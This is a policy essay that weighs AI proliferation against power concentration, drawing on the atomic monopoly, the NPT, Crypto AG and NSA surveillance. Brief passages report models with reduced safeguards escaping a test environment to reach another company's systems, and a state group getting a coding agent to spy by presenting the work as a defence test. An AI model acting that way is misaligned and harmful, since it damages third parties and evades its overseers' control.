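# Power concentration as the price of restricting frontier AI to a few states

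## The choice between too many and too few developers of frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few firms in the United States and China build them. The models write software, do research and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A hospital, an army or a gang that breaks into computer networks can use the same skills. Governments therefore have to decide who else may have the models, as they once did with nuclear technology.

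Proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to more states, firms or groups, increases the number of people who could cause a disaster. But restriction leaves the capability with a few states and the firms inside them, and may give them a power that nobody else can check. How much this matters depends on what one expects AI to become. Much of the debate is about the prospect of AGI (AI that can do essentially all economically useful work that people can do) and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task). A monopoly on a good coding assistant would be a commercial nuisance, while a monopoly on superintelligence might leave everyone else with no bargaining power.

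### Who has frontier AI now

The scarce input to frontier AI is compute, the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) observes that people can copy or steal software and data fairly easily. Leading AI chips are harder to obtain. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of them, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Cost also keeps most states out. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projected that the largest training run would cost about $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028.

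The best recent figures on the distribution of AI chips come from the research organisation Epoch AI. Its *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) put the American share of the AI compute installed since 2022 at 72% and the Chinese share at about 10%, which leaves 18% for all other countries. The Chinese figure is the least certain because Epoch AI works from customs records, in which smuggled chips are hard to trace. In April 2026 it estimated that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's total compute. The Federal Reserve (2026) treated Epoch AI's earlier data on Chinese systems, from May 2025, as a lower bound. Those data gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15%, but they measured the performance of large chip clusters, so the drop in China's share may partly reflect the change of method. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, expects the American share to reach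 80% by 2028 (IANS, *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028*, 2026).

National shares of AI compute don't show how concentrated it is among companies. Most of the US share belongs to a handful of companies under one government. By Epoch AI's count, five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

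*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) traces the most capable models to a few firms in the United States and China, where the chips are also concentrated. But Chinese firms such as Moonshot and Alibaba now lead in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In July 2026, British and American government testers had Moonshot's Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step intrusion into a simulated corporate network, a task that would take a human expert about twenty hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the intrusion in one of ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten, though their safeguards were switched off for the test. A rule confining frontier AI to the United States and China would do little to limit access to it while Chinese firms kept publishing such models.

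### Why fewer developers might be safer

Emery-Xu and colleagues divide the risks into accidents, misuse and structural risks (dangers that arise from the incentives a technology creates). Having more developers plausibly makes all three worse.

The first risk of having many developers is accidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in what the company took for an isolated test environment, had found an unknown vulnerability and reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people involved, who had disabled the safeguards and isolated the environment badly. If they are right, every new developer is one more organisation that has to manage safeguards and isolation correctly every time. The accident that worries people most is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers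 did not intend, because if the system is capable enough, one careless developer might be enough to cause it.

Misuse, the deliberate harmful use of AI by the people who control it, also needs only one bad actor. Researchers at a small drug company in North Carolina used their AI tools to search for toxic molecules and found 40,000 candidates within hours, including the nerve agent VX. Emery-Xu and colleagues, who describe this case, argue that if AI makes possible weapons that cannot be defended against, it is probably imperative to keep those weapons in few hands. Each additional developer also gives thieves another place to steal a model from. Rivalry gives a firm or state that fears losing a race a reason to skimp on safety. Finally, there are fewer suspects when somebody breaks a rule if there are few competitors.

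In November 2025 the American developer Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used the company's coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The group used a commercial model rather than building its own frontier model, and got it to carry out the work by presenting the spying as a test of defences. Reducing the number of developers would not have stopped the group unless the remaining developers had also monitored their users more closely.

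### What the few could do with it

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs draw on the sociologist Max Weber's description of power as the chance of carrying out one's own will despite resistance. Power is concentrated, in this sense, when few actors can secure what they want against the resistance of everyone else. Stead and Hobbs call the concentration extreme when three conditions hold together: AI has let one actor or a small group acquire the power, the holders use it to severely disempower most people, and the result is so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The last condition is usually called lock-in, meaning that the distribution of power can no longer be changed from within. This definition is strict enough to exclude a state that merely sells AI on harsh terms.

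One objection to restriction is that it creates a hegemon that can impose harsh terms on other states and answers to nobody abroad. Abecassis and colleagues argue that states without frontier AI must choose between "dependency" and "weakness". They can buy American or Chinese systems, which lets the seller copy their data, withhold the best models or cut them off. Or they can abstain and fall behind in productivity, science and arms. Abecassis and colleagues want middle powers to build a frontier model together, so they have an interest in making both options look bleak. Still, a state with hardly any compute has no obvious third option. Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026) summarises a less dramatic complaint from Aditya Vashistha, a Cornell professor, that people outside the two leading countries have little say over safety standards or the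 languages that models support, although their schools and hospitals use the models too.

Another objection is that those who hold frontier AI could misuse it themselves. Rulers who wanted to abuse their position have always needed help. Stead and Hobbs list generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, who could refuse or mount a coup, and ordinary people, whose labour, military service and cooperation a government could not do without. Boards and senior executives have constrained company bosses. AI that did these people's work would take away their leverage. This risk exists even without restriction, but restriction could well make it worse, because outsiders without comparable systems would find it harder to detect abuse and harder still to act against it.

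Rivals may also provide safety. A rival able to hit back normally prevents anyone from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to impose one's will on all rivals and keep doing so. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that once the United States and the Soviet Union each had nuclear forces that could survive a first strike, an extra warhead was worth little to either, and they could agree to reduce their arsenals. Without a rival, this check is lost, and the loss matters more if a lead in AI compounds. The United States did not use its brief nuclear monopoly to subdue the world, but Emery-Xu and colleagues see no reason to expect the same restraint from whoever develops transformative AI.

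A reply in the same article is that rivals close to parity may race harder and cut more corners, whereas a developer far ahead can be careful without losing its lead. It is an open question whether a near-equal rival mainly deters a developer or mainly spurs it on, and much of the disagreement about restriction depends on the answer.

### Three forms of restriction

"Restricting frontier AI" can mean arrangements that distribute power very differently. Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss three that governments could set up on purpose.

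The most familiar option for restricting frontier AI is a club that excludes others, on the model of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A few states build the technology under agreed norms of use, deny it to the rest, and compensate them with some of its benefits, for instance by letting them query models that stay on the club's computers. This is a two-tier regime, meaning rules that let some states build or use frontier AI and deny or ration it to others. It has the best historical precedents because powerful states like a regime that protects their lead. It also needs little inspection, since customs officers can follow goods across borders without anybody looking inside a great power's laboratories. One state can start alone with export controls, which require a government licence before a technology goes to foreigners. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that such a regime would probably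 make a stratified world unavoidable.

A pooled international monopoly would put the most advanced work in one body under international agreement and stop everyone else from doing it, most likely by controlling the chip supply. Inspectors would no longer need to judge whether a national training run was permissible, because there would be no national runs at that level. The danger would instead come from the body itself, which might seize power or fall under the control of a group of member states.

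Limits on everyone would bind the leading states too. Governments could enforce a cap on AI development themselves, or an international agency could verify it and perhaps hold a veto over large training runs. Of the three options, this is the only one that allows nobody to exceed the cap, and it is the hardest to police. Inspectors would have to catch cheating early enough for other states to act before the balance of power shifted. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear example of major powers accepting such limits on a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute. The ban on biological weapons is not a clear example because the great powers that signed it had nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union broke it anyway.

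One state or firm could also pull so far ahead that it dominates without any agreement. A club that falls apart could lead to this outcome.

### A worked example with invented numbers

An example with made-up numbers shows how the two dangers trade off. Suppose that each developer of frontier AI has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. With *n* developers, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. Suppose also that the chance of a developer abusing its power is 20%/*n*, so it is 20% with one developer and falls as rivals appear. Adding the two chances slightly overstates the total risk because it double-counts cases in which both happen. The last column repeats the sum with a 5% chance of catastrophe per developer.

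| Developers | Chance of abuse | Total risk at 1% each | Total risk at 5% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 21% | 25% |
| 2 | 10% | 12% | 19.8% |
| 5 | 4% | 8.9% | 26.6% |
| 10 | 2% | 11.6% | 42.1% |

If each developer carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, the total risk is lowest with five developers; at 5% each, it is lowest with two. When the individual risks are small, the best number is close to the square root of the ratio of the abuse risk to the catastrophe risk per developer, which here is √(20/1), or about 4.5, and √(20/5), or 2. On these assumptions, even someone who thinks developers are five times as dangerous should want more than one.

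This result depends entirely on its assumptions. Independence is doubtful because shared models and infrastructure can make failures correlated, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* Correlation would lower the chance of at least one catastrophe, while racing would increase it by raising each developer's own risk as the field grew. The sum also treats a catastrophe and an abuse as equally bad, and it covers a single period. If the 1% recurred every year, five developers would have about a 40% chance of at least one catastrophe within a decade. Emery-Xu and colleagues make the same point without numbers, arguing that keeping the group small is enough only if the temptation to take risks fades as the technology matures.

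The weakest assumption may be that abuse becomes less likely as the number of developers grows. If one government can command all five of five firms, it may in practice hold all the power. If the chance of abuse stayed at 20% regardless of the number of developers, the total risk would be 21% with one developer and 24.9% with five, so a monopoly would have the lowest risk.

Nobody can look up the true values. What can be examined is how earlier exclusive capabilities turned out, and how current restrictions and proposals would work. Four questions bring out what matters in each case:

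- Who held the capability: a state, a few firms, or one agency inside a government?
- What restrained them, whether law, rivals, allies or only their own judgement?
- How long did the lead last? A monopoly that ends in four years leaves less time for abuse than one that ends in forty.
- Who gained from the exclusion, and so had a reason to keep it going after the danger had passed?

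## The American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb until the Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949. After dropping two on Japan in August 1945, the United States kept the weapon but did not use it in war again during those four years. If American leaders held back on principle or because their institutions stopped them, a future monopolist might do the same, but the case is much less reassuring if they held back because they had hardly any bombs.

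### Few bombs and fewer aircraft

The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* recounts how the US Energy Secretary, Hazel O'Leary, released official figures for the early stockpile in 1993. Books still give different numbers, partly because other counts are higher. The table compares the Department of Energy's 1993 figures with those in *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002* by NRDC, an American environmental group. A megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT.

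| Year | Weapons (Department of Energy) | Total yield in megatons (Department of Energy) | Weapons (NRDC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |

Military planners thought that defeating the Soviet Union would take about 400 bombs, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). By either count, the stockpile reached that number only in 1951, after the monopoly had ended.

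Even these figures overstate the arsenal's readiness. In January 1947 a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over the bombs from the army, and in April it briefed President Truman. According to the military historian Phillip Meilinger in *Early Atomic Air* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2012), Truman learned that the country had thirteen bombs, all in parts, and few people who could assemble one. Truman, who had been president for two years, was visibly shocked.

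Only specially modified B-29 bombers could carry the atomic bomb. Jacob Battle counts twenty-two of them in 1947, and Strategic Air Command, which flew them, had no access to the bombs. Accuracy was also poor: in a test at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, a crew that had practised for months missed its target ship by nearly half a mile in perfect weather. Meilinger adds that the programme's secrecy kept information from American airmen more effectively than from Soviet spies.

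### The plan for international control

Some officials expected the monopoly to be short. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), two leading science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. In March 1946 a group of experts that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drafted a plan for giving up the weapon. Their plan, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, written for a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, estimated that the monopoly would last five to twenty years.

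The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed to take dangerous atomic work away from nations altogether. Much of the work needed for a power station is also needed for a bomb, and the report's experts doubted that inspectors could police rival nations that were all doing it. An international Atomic Development Authority would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium and run every plant that could make bomb material, while nations kept harmless activities under licence. This would make inspection easier, since any national uranium mine would be illegal whatever its purpose. The Authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that a state that seized those on its soil would gain no great lead and would alert the others. One of the plan's technical premises, that nuclear fuel could be "denatured" so that nobody could make a bomb from it, was wrong.

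Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had put in charge of the negotiations, presented a tougher version to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. In outline, the sequence in his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), was this:

1. States sign a treaty that sets out the Authority's powers and the violations it may punish, such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of its plants.
2. The Authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium and takes control of them.
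3. It takes over the plants that make bomb material in dangerous quantities, and licenses and inspects the rest.
4. Violators face swift punishment, which no great power can veto.
5. Once all this works, the United States stops making bombs, disposes of those it has and hands over its remaining know-how.

Baruch himself added the proposal to remove the veto, and much of the argument that followed was about it. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the change was pointless, because if a state broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whether or not the Security Council approved.

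### Why the Soviet Union refused

The order of the steps gave the Soviet Union a much better reason to refuse than the veto did. It would have to open its territory and reveal its uranium early on, while the United States could keep its bombs and go on making more until the end. The American experts had told their own government that if the plan broke down halfway, the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". Zaidi and Dafoe liken this sequence to a hidden American veto, because the United States could leave after the survey having given up very little.

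Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, made the same criticism in 1946. He argued that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue negotiating. A survey of Soviet mines and plants would also have given the United States, the only country with atomic bombers, a list of targets.

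Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded on 19 June by proposing the opposite order. States would first ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect, and the veto would stay. Washington found this just as unacceptable, because the United States would have to disarm before it knew whether the controls worked. David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, recounts that in October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, denounced the American plan as a way to preserve the monopoly. By November Molotov and Stalin had agreed to offer permanent international inspection. But when the commission voted on 31 December, ten members backed Baruch's proposals while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan failed because the Soviet Union was certain to veto it in the Security Council.

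A fairer order of steps would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe find that the Truman administration had also lost hope of an agreement by the middle of 1946 and kept negotiating for propaganda. The Soviet objection to the order of steps was sound, but it may not have been Stalin's real reason for rejecting the plan. The same objection would apply to any agreement in which the leading state gives up its advantage last, because the other states have only its word that it will do so.

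### The argument for using the monopoly while it lasted

Some people wanted to act before the Soviet Union had a bomb. They reasoned that two hostile nuclear powers would eventually fight, and that such a war would be far worse than one fought while only the United States had the bomb. Generals including Henry Arnold and Curtis LeMay favoured force. James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, wrote in 1947 of "our years of opportunity". In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving Moscow an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have the United States bomb its atomic plants.

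The most surprising advocate of preventive war was the philosopher Bertrand Russell, a well-known pacifist. One listener remembered Russell concluding in a speech that America should launch a nuclear attack before the Soviet Union acquired the bomb. Russell for a time denied having held this view. But when a BBC interviewer asked him in 1959 whether he had advocated a preventive war against Soviet Russia, he said it was "entirely true, and I don't repent of it" (The Spectator, 1996). In a passage quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Distinguished Dissenter*, he explained that he had wanted to threaten war only over international control of atomic weapons. His aim was to avoid "a war in which both sides possessed the power of producing world-wide disaster".

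Two philosophers disagree about what to call this position. Perkins, in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, grants that Russell publicly backed a form of preventive war, but a conditional one: the West should fight only if Moscow refused international control under threat, and Russell apparently expected it to give way. Lackey, in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*, thinks Russell plainly called for war. The distinction matters more for judging Russell's character than for judging the policy, because a threat of this kind works only if the state making it is ready to carry it out, and Gromyko's testimony suggests that Stalin would have refused. In 1947 the United States would have had thirteen unassembled bombs to back the threat.

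### Why the United States held back

Military weakness explains much of American restraint. The United States had few bombs, and its planners had little idea where the Soviet atomic plants were. Most of the American army had gone home, and the Red Army could have answered an atomic attack by invading western Europe. Zaidi and Dafoe estimate that the Soviet Union would probably have held Europe and parts of Asia for at least a year, and that the war would have killed millions. America's allies would have suffered much of the harm, and they had some say in whether to attack because American bombers needed bases on their soil.

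Domestic politics also discouraged an attack on the Soviet Union. Voters wanted demobilisation, and many people felt that a surprise attack would violate what America stood for. The government was complacent too. It expected years more of superiority, so it had little reason to strike immediately. One war plan assumed that the monopoly would last until 1956. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, was trying to corner the world's high-grade uranium and thought that Soviet industry could not cope with poorer ore. He even supported publishing an official primer on how the Americans had built the bomb, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of it.

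Truman also seems to have felt moral revulsion at the bomb. Lilienthal, head of the Atomic Energy Commission, recorded in his diary in July 1948 that Truman refused to treat it as an ordinary military weapon because it killed women, children and unarmed people. That month Truman kept the bombs in civilian custody, against the wishes of the armed forces. Civilian custody is the best sign of institutional restraint in this case, although it depended on one president's choice. The armed forces began to get custody during the Korean War.

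The years after the monopoly help to separate the explanations for American restraint. The stockpile grew to 299 weapons in 1950 and 841 in 1952, while the Soviet Union had only a few. Public support for preventive war rose after 1950, and members of Congress began to discuss it openly. The United States still did not attack, so a shortage of bombs can't fully explain its restraint. By then, however, Soviet retaliation was another reason for caution. For the monopoly years themselves, limited military means and Europe's vulnerability seem sufficient reasons to observers and historians, so it is impossible to tell whether moral scruple would have been enough without them.

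### What the monopoly bought

The atomic monopoly brought the United States few identifiable gains. James Byrnes, Truman's Secretary of State, had hoped the bomb would make Soviet negotiators more pliable, and took up international control of atomic energy after finding that it didn't. During the monopoly Stalin tightened his hold on eastern Europe, and in June 1948 he blockaded West Berlin. Truman sent B-29s to Britain, though not ones modified to carry atomic bombs, and the blockade lasted almost another year. Holloway argued in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the weapon made Stalin warier of starting a war but also less willing to compromise, because he did not want to look frightened.

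The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann looked for a coercive benefit in 210 compellent threats, in which one state demands that another change its behaviour or give something up. They counted a threat as successful when the target complied without a fight. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, nuclear states succeeded ten times, or 20% of the time, compared with 32% for other states. Having nuclear weapons when the target had none gave no statistical advantage.

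Ten successes at a 20% success rate means only about fifty nuclear cases, so the gap between 20% and 32% could be chance. The finding that monopoly did not help is more important, but the data leave out cases in which a weak state gave way before anyone threatened it. Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal, in *Winning with the Bomb* (2009), studied international crises instead of explicit threats and found that nuclear states were more likely to prevail against opponents without the weapon. The two results are compatible if nuclear weapons affect what others dare to do more than they help their owners extract concessions. That is close to Sechser and Fuhrmann's own conclusion, summarised in CISAC's *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*, that the weapons serve mainly for deterrence and self-defence.

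The gains were easier to see at home. Meilinger describes airmen who believed the future of their service depended on atomic weapons. By 1949, admirals were fighting them in Congress over funding.

### Waltz and Sagan on the spread of the bomb

Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international relations, argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981) that gradual spread like this makes states more careful. In a conventional war, a government can hope to win with few losses, or to lose only a province. Against a nuclear opponent it could lose its cities, and even a small chance of that is enough to deter it. A small arsenal is enough, provided the attacker cannot be sure of destroying all of it. Waltz could cite the fact that nuclear powers had never fought a full-scale war, and that China and the Soviet Union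 both kept their border clashes of 1969 limited. He favoured slow spread because it would give new nuclear states time to learn.

Scott Sagan replied that military organisations, not governments, handle nuclear weapons, and that these organisations have their own interests and routines. Officers tend to see war as inevitable and so to favour striking early, as many American generals did in these years. Military organisations also have accidents. For *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan searched American military records and found a long list of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. Because the alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin was wired wrongly, pilots there were ordered to take off in nuclear-armed fighters, and an officer had to stop them on the runway.

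Waltz and Sagan could both cite the 1999 fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil as evidence for their views. Waltz thought it confirmed that nuclear states keep their wars small. Sagan pointed out that Pakistan's generals had started it, with little civilian control, because they believed nuclear weapons made it safe to do so.

Waltz is right that none of the near misses led to a nuclear war, but a good record over several decades with at most nine nuclear states can't rule out a risk of, say, 1% a year. Sagan's examples show that there was a risk, but not how large it was. His argument is strongest for the years when a new nuclear state has a few bombs that an enemy might still destroy. The Soviet Union was in that position just after 1949, when Americans talked most openly of preventive war. A monopoly may therefore be most dangerous around the time it ends.

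### A permanent club and a promise to disarm

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members renounce the bomb and accept international inspection. In return they keep a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and under Article VI every party undertakes to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

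This bargain is unequal. Inspectors check whether a country such as Brazil or Japan keeps its promise, but Article VI has no deadline, inspectors or penalty. At first the members without nuclear weapons had some leverage, because the treaty ran for only twenty-five years. In 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely. India, which had never joined, tested more nuclear bombs in 1998.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has probably helped keep the number of nuclear states low. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be fifteen to twenty-five by the 1970s, and today there are nine. Disarmament has gone less well. The American stockpile has fallen by 88%, from a peak of 31,255 warheads in 1967 to 3,748 in 2023, but mostly because the Cold War ended and Washington made agreements with Moscow. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February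 2026. All five nuclear states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises still have nuclear weapons, and China is building more.

The treaty's review conference failed in May 2026, as it had in 2015 and 2022. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes all three deadlocks to regional disputes, this time over Iran, so the failures do not simply reflect opposition to the nuclear powers. But disarmament remains one of the main divisions among the members (Khotcholava, 2026, *The fault lines that persist six months on*). After fifty-eight years, the states that gave up the bomb still cannot make the others keep their side of the bargain.

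### How far the comparison with AI goes

The atomic monopoly is evidence of one holder's restraint over four years, with a weapon that was scarce and hard to use. Frontier AI would probably not be scarce in the same way. The United States needed six years to get from two bombs to the 400 its planners wanted, whereas a developer can run as many copies of a trained model at once as its chips allow. Zaidi and Dafoe add that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, has no obvious point at which a further lead stops being useful. A holder of frontier AI could also use it every day, in secret and without killing anyone, so neither horror at the weapon nor fear of a war in Europe would restrain it.

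## Crypto AG and the NSA: surveillance and cyber powers without outside checks

Intelligence agencies have long had advantages of this kind. From 1970 the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, owned Crypto AG, a company that made cipher machines for much of the world. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and decodes foreign communications, later collected phone and internet data on a scale that the public learned of only in 2013. It also kept some flaws in common software secret so that it could break into foreign computers. Each of these advantages lasted longer than the atomic monopoly.

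### The cipher company that two spy agencies owned

Boris Hagelin, the Swedish inventor who founded Crypto AG, had made code machines for American troops during the Second World War. In 1951 he met the American codebreaker William Friedman in Washington. According to the National Security Archive (2020), a research group that publishes declassified documents, the meeting laid the basis for a "gentlemen's understanding" that gave the United States some control over the company's devices. When Hagelin retired in 1970, the CIA and the BND bought Crypto AG together and used Liechtenstein's secrecy laws to hide their ownership. From then on, as Miller reported in *The intelligence coup of the century* (2020), the CIA and the NSA controlled almost everything the company did, including whom it hired and which countries it tried to sell to.

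The weakness was in the machines' mathematics, so a customer who opened one would have found no hidden component. A cipher machine of this type uses a secret key to produce a long stream of characters that look random, and it mixes that stream with the message. If the stream never repeats, an eavesdropper can learn almost nothing about the message. In the rigged machines it did repeat, "at short enough intervals for NSA experts" to find the pattern, according to a passage that a reader quoted under the security expert Bruce Schneier's post *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* (2020). When two messages share a piece of the stream, a codebreaker can subtract one from the other to cancel it out. This leaves a blend of two ordinary texts, which a computer can separate because some letters and words are much more common than others.

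More than 120 countries bought Crypto AG's equipment, including Iran, India, Pakistan, several Latin American military governments and the Vatican. At times, including in the 1980s, roughly 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from the company's machines. The CIA and the BND split the company's profits and spent them on other operations.

Miller describes how the United States used decoded messages to follow the deliberations of Iran's leaders during the hostage crisis that began in 1979, and to give Britain information about Argentina's forces during the Falklands War of 1982. After a bomb exploded in a Berlin discotheque in 1986, American codebreakers read messages in which Libyan officials congratulated themselves. The codebreakers also tracked South American dictators' assassination campaigns. Kornbluh (2020), of the National Security Archive, asks what American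 officials knew about such abuses, when they knew it, and whether they had a duty to act. A secret monopoly on information makes those questions hard to ask at the time, because officials who warned a victim would have risked revealing how they knew.

The Soviet Union and China suspected that Crypto AG had Western links and never bought its machines. So the two rivals best able to retaliate largely escaped the operation, and the states exposed to it were mostly weaker, neutral or friendly. The West Germans were often aghast at how readily the Americans spied on allies, but could do little to stop it. In 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman who did not know the machines were rigged, and held him for nine months. The BND decided that the risk of exposure had become too great and left the operation. The CIA bought its share and carried on alone, starting in June 1994 according to Crypto Museum,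 a Dutch online museum of cipher equipment.

Competition finally made Crypto AG less useful as strong encryption spread online, and the CIA sold off the company's assets in 2018. The public learned the truth in February 2020, when The Washington Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and Swiss television reported on the CIA's and the BND's internal histories. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry concluded later that year that Switzerland's own intelligence service had known of the arrangement since 1993. More than a dozen countries were still using Crypto AG's products in 2020.

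### What the NSA collected, and whose privacy the law protected

Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of secret NSA documents in 2013. On 5 June The Guardian published a court order that made the phone company Verizon hand over records of all its customers' calls every day. The records included the numbers, time and length of each call, but not what people said. Analysts needed a reason to link a phone number to terrorism before searching the records for it. They could then trace the number's contacts, those contacts' contacts, and one step further. If everyone has 75 contacts and none of these overlap, three steps from a single number lead to more than 420,000 people.

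Under another programme, PRISM, American firms such as Google, Microsoft and Facebook had to hand over the content of targets' emails and chats. The NSA selected the targets, who had to be foreigners outside the United States, and there were 89,138 in 2013. A special surveillance court approved the selection rules once a year after hearing only the government's side, but no judge approved individual targets. The NSA also got the messages Americans exchanged with targets.

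The NSA's third kind of collection took place abroad under a presidential order, with no court involved. According to the leaked documents, the agency and its British partner, GCHQ, copied data from the private links that Google and Yahoo each used to connect their own data centres. Both companies had been complying with PRISM, and neither knew about the tapping.

Under American law, protection from surveillance depended on nationality and location. To target an American's messages, the government normally needed a judge to find probable cause that the person was an agent of a foreign power. Foreigners abroad had no such protection, because American courts do not extend the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches to them. In January 2014 President Obama ordered agencies to give foreigners some of the safeguards that limited how long agencies could keep Americans' data and with whom they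 could share it. This was a real concession, but a later president could withdraw it.

The NSA treated the leaders of friendly countries like any other foreigners. In October 2013 Der Spiegel reported that the agency had targeted the mobile phone of Angela Merkel, the German chancellor. The Guardian then published a 2006 NSA memo about an American official who had given the agency 200 phone numbers, including those of 35 world leaders. According to the memo, the numbers had produced little worth reporting. Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, postponed a state visit to Washington over the spying. Obama promised not to monitor the leaders of close allies without a compelling national security reason. German prosecutors dropped their investigation of the Merkel case in 2015 for lack of evidence. Germany's position was weaker by then, because Germans had learned that the BND had also been spying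 on European allies, partly on the NSA's behalf.

### Did the programmes stop attacks?

General Keith Alexander, who ran the NSA, defended the programmes in June 2013 by saying they had helped disrupt 54 terrorist plots or activities. When senators pressed him in October, he conceded that the phone records had been decisive in only one or two. The best-documented of these involved a San Diego taxi driver who had sent about $8,500 to a Somali militant group.

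Two review boards with access to classified files looked into the claims. Five experts appointed by Obama reported in December 2013 that the phone records had not been essential to preventing attacks, and that investigators could have obtained what they needed with ordinary court orders. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, found no case in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation into a threat to the United States. But the same board's July report on PRISM and related collection was much more favourable. The board found about thirty cases in which the government had first learned of terrorists or plots through that programme, and saw no sign of deliberate abuse.

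The agencies had a good defence for the more targeted programme but a very poor one for the most sweeping. Officials had defended the two together, so people outside the agencies could not have told them apart.

The NSA also pointed to its internal controls, which did find violations. One audit found 2,776 breaches of privacy rules or legal limits in a year, most unintentional. The agency's inspector general knew of twelve cases of deliberate misuse in a decade, several by staff who had spied on partners or former partners. The surveillance court was stricter than its critics often acknowledge. In 2009 it learned that only 1,935 of the 17,835 phone numbers on an NSA watch list met the legal standard, and for some months it made the agency seek permission for searches. Yet the judges knew about such problems because the government had reported them, sometimes years late, so oversight of this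 kind depends on the honesty and competence of the agency being overseen.

### EternalBlue: a secret flaw that others learned to use

Spies can use a software flaw that the manufacturer does not know about, but the flaw also endangers everyone who runs the software. The NSA had a tool, EternalBlue, that exploited such a flaw in Windows network file sharing. It let an intruder take over a machine without its owner clicking on anything. Telling Microsoft would have protected every Windows user, but the NSA would have lost the tool.

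American officials weigh such choices through the interagency Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The case for secrecy is stronger if they believe that "nobody but us" can exploit the flaw, an assumption common enough to have an abbreviation, NOBUS. Former officials told The Washington Post in 2017 that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years. Some had discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep secret, but the intelligence it produced was too good to give up.

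In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools it had somehow obtained from the NSA. The agency warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. On 14 April, the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, one of these tools, online.

Many organisations had not installed the patch by 12 May, when a program called WannaCry began locking files and demanding ransom. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In England, hospitals and surgeries cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and the health department later put the cost to the health service at £92 million. Estimates of worldwide damage range from $4 billion to $8 billion.

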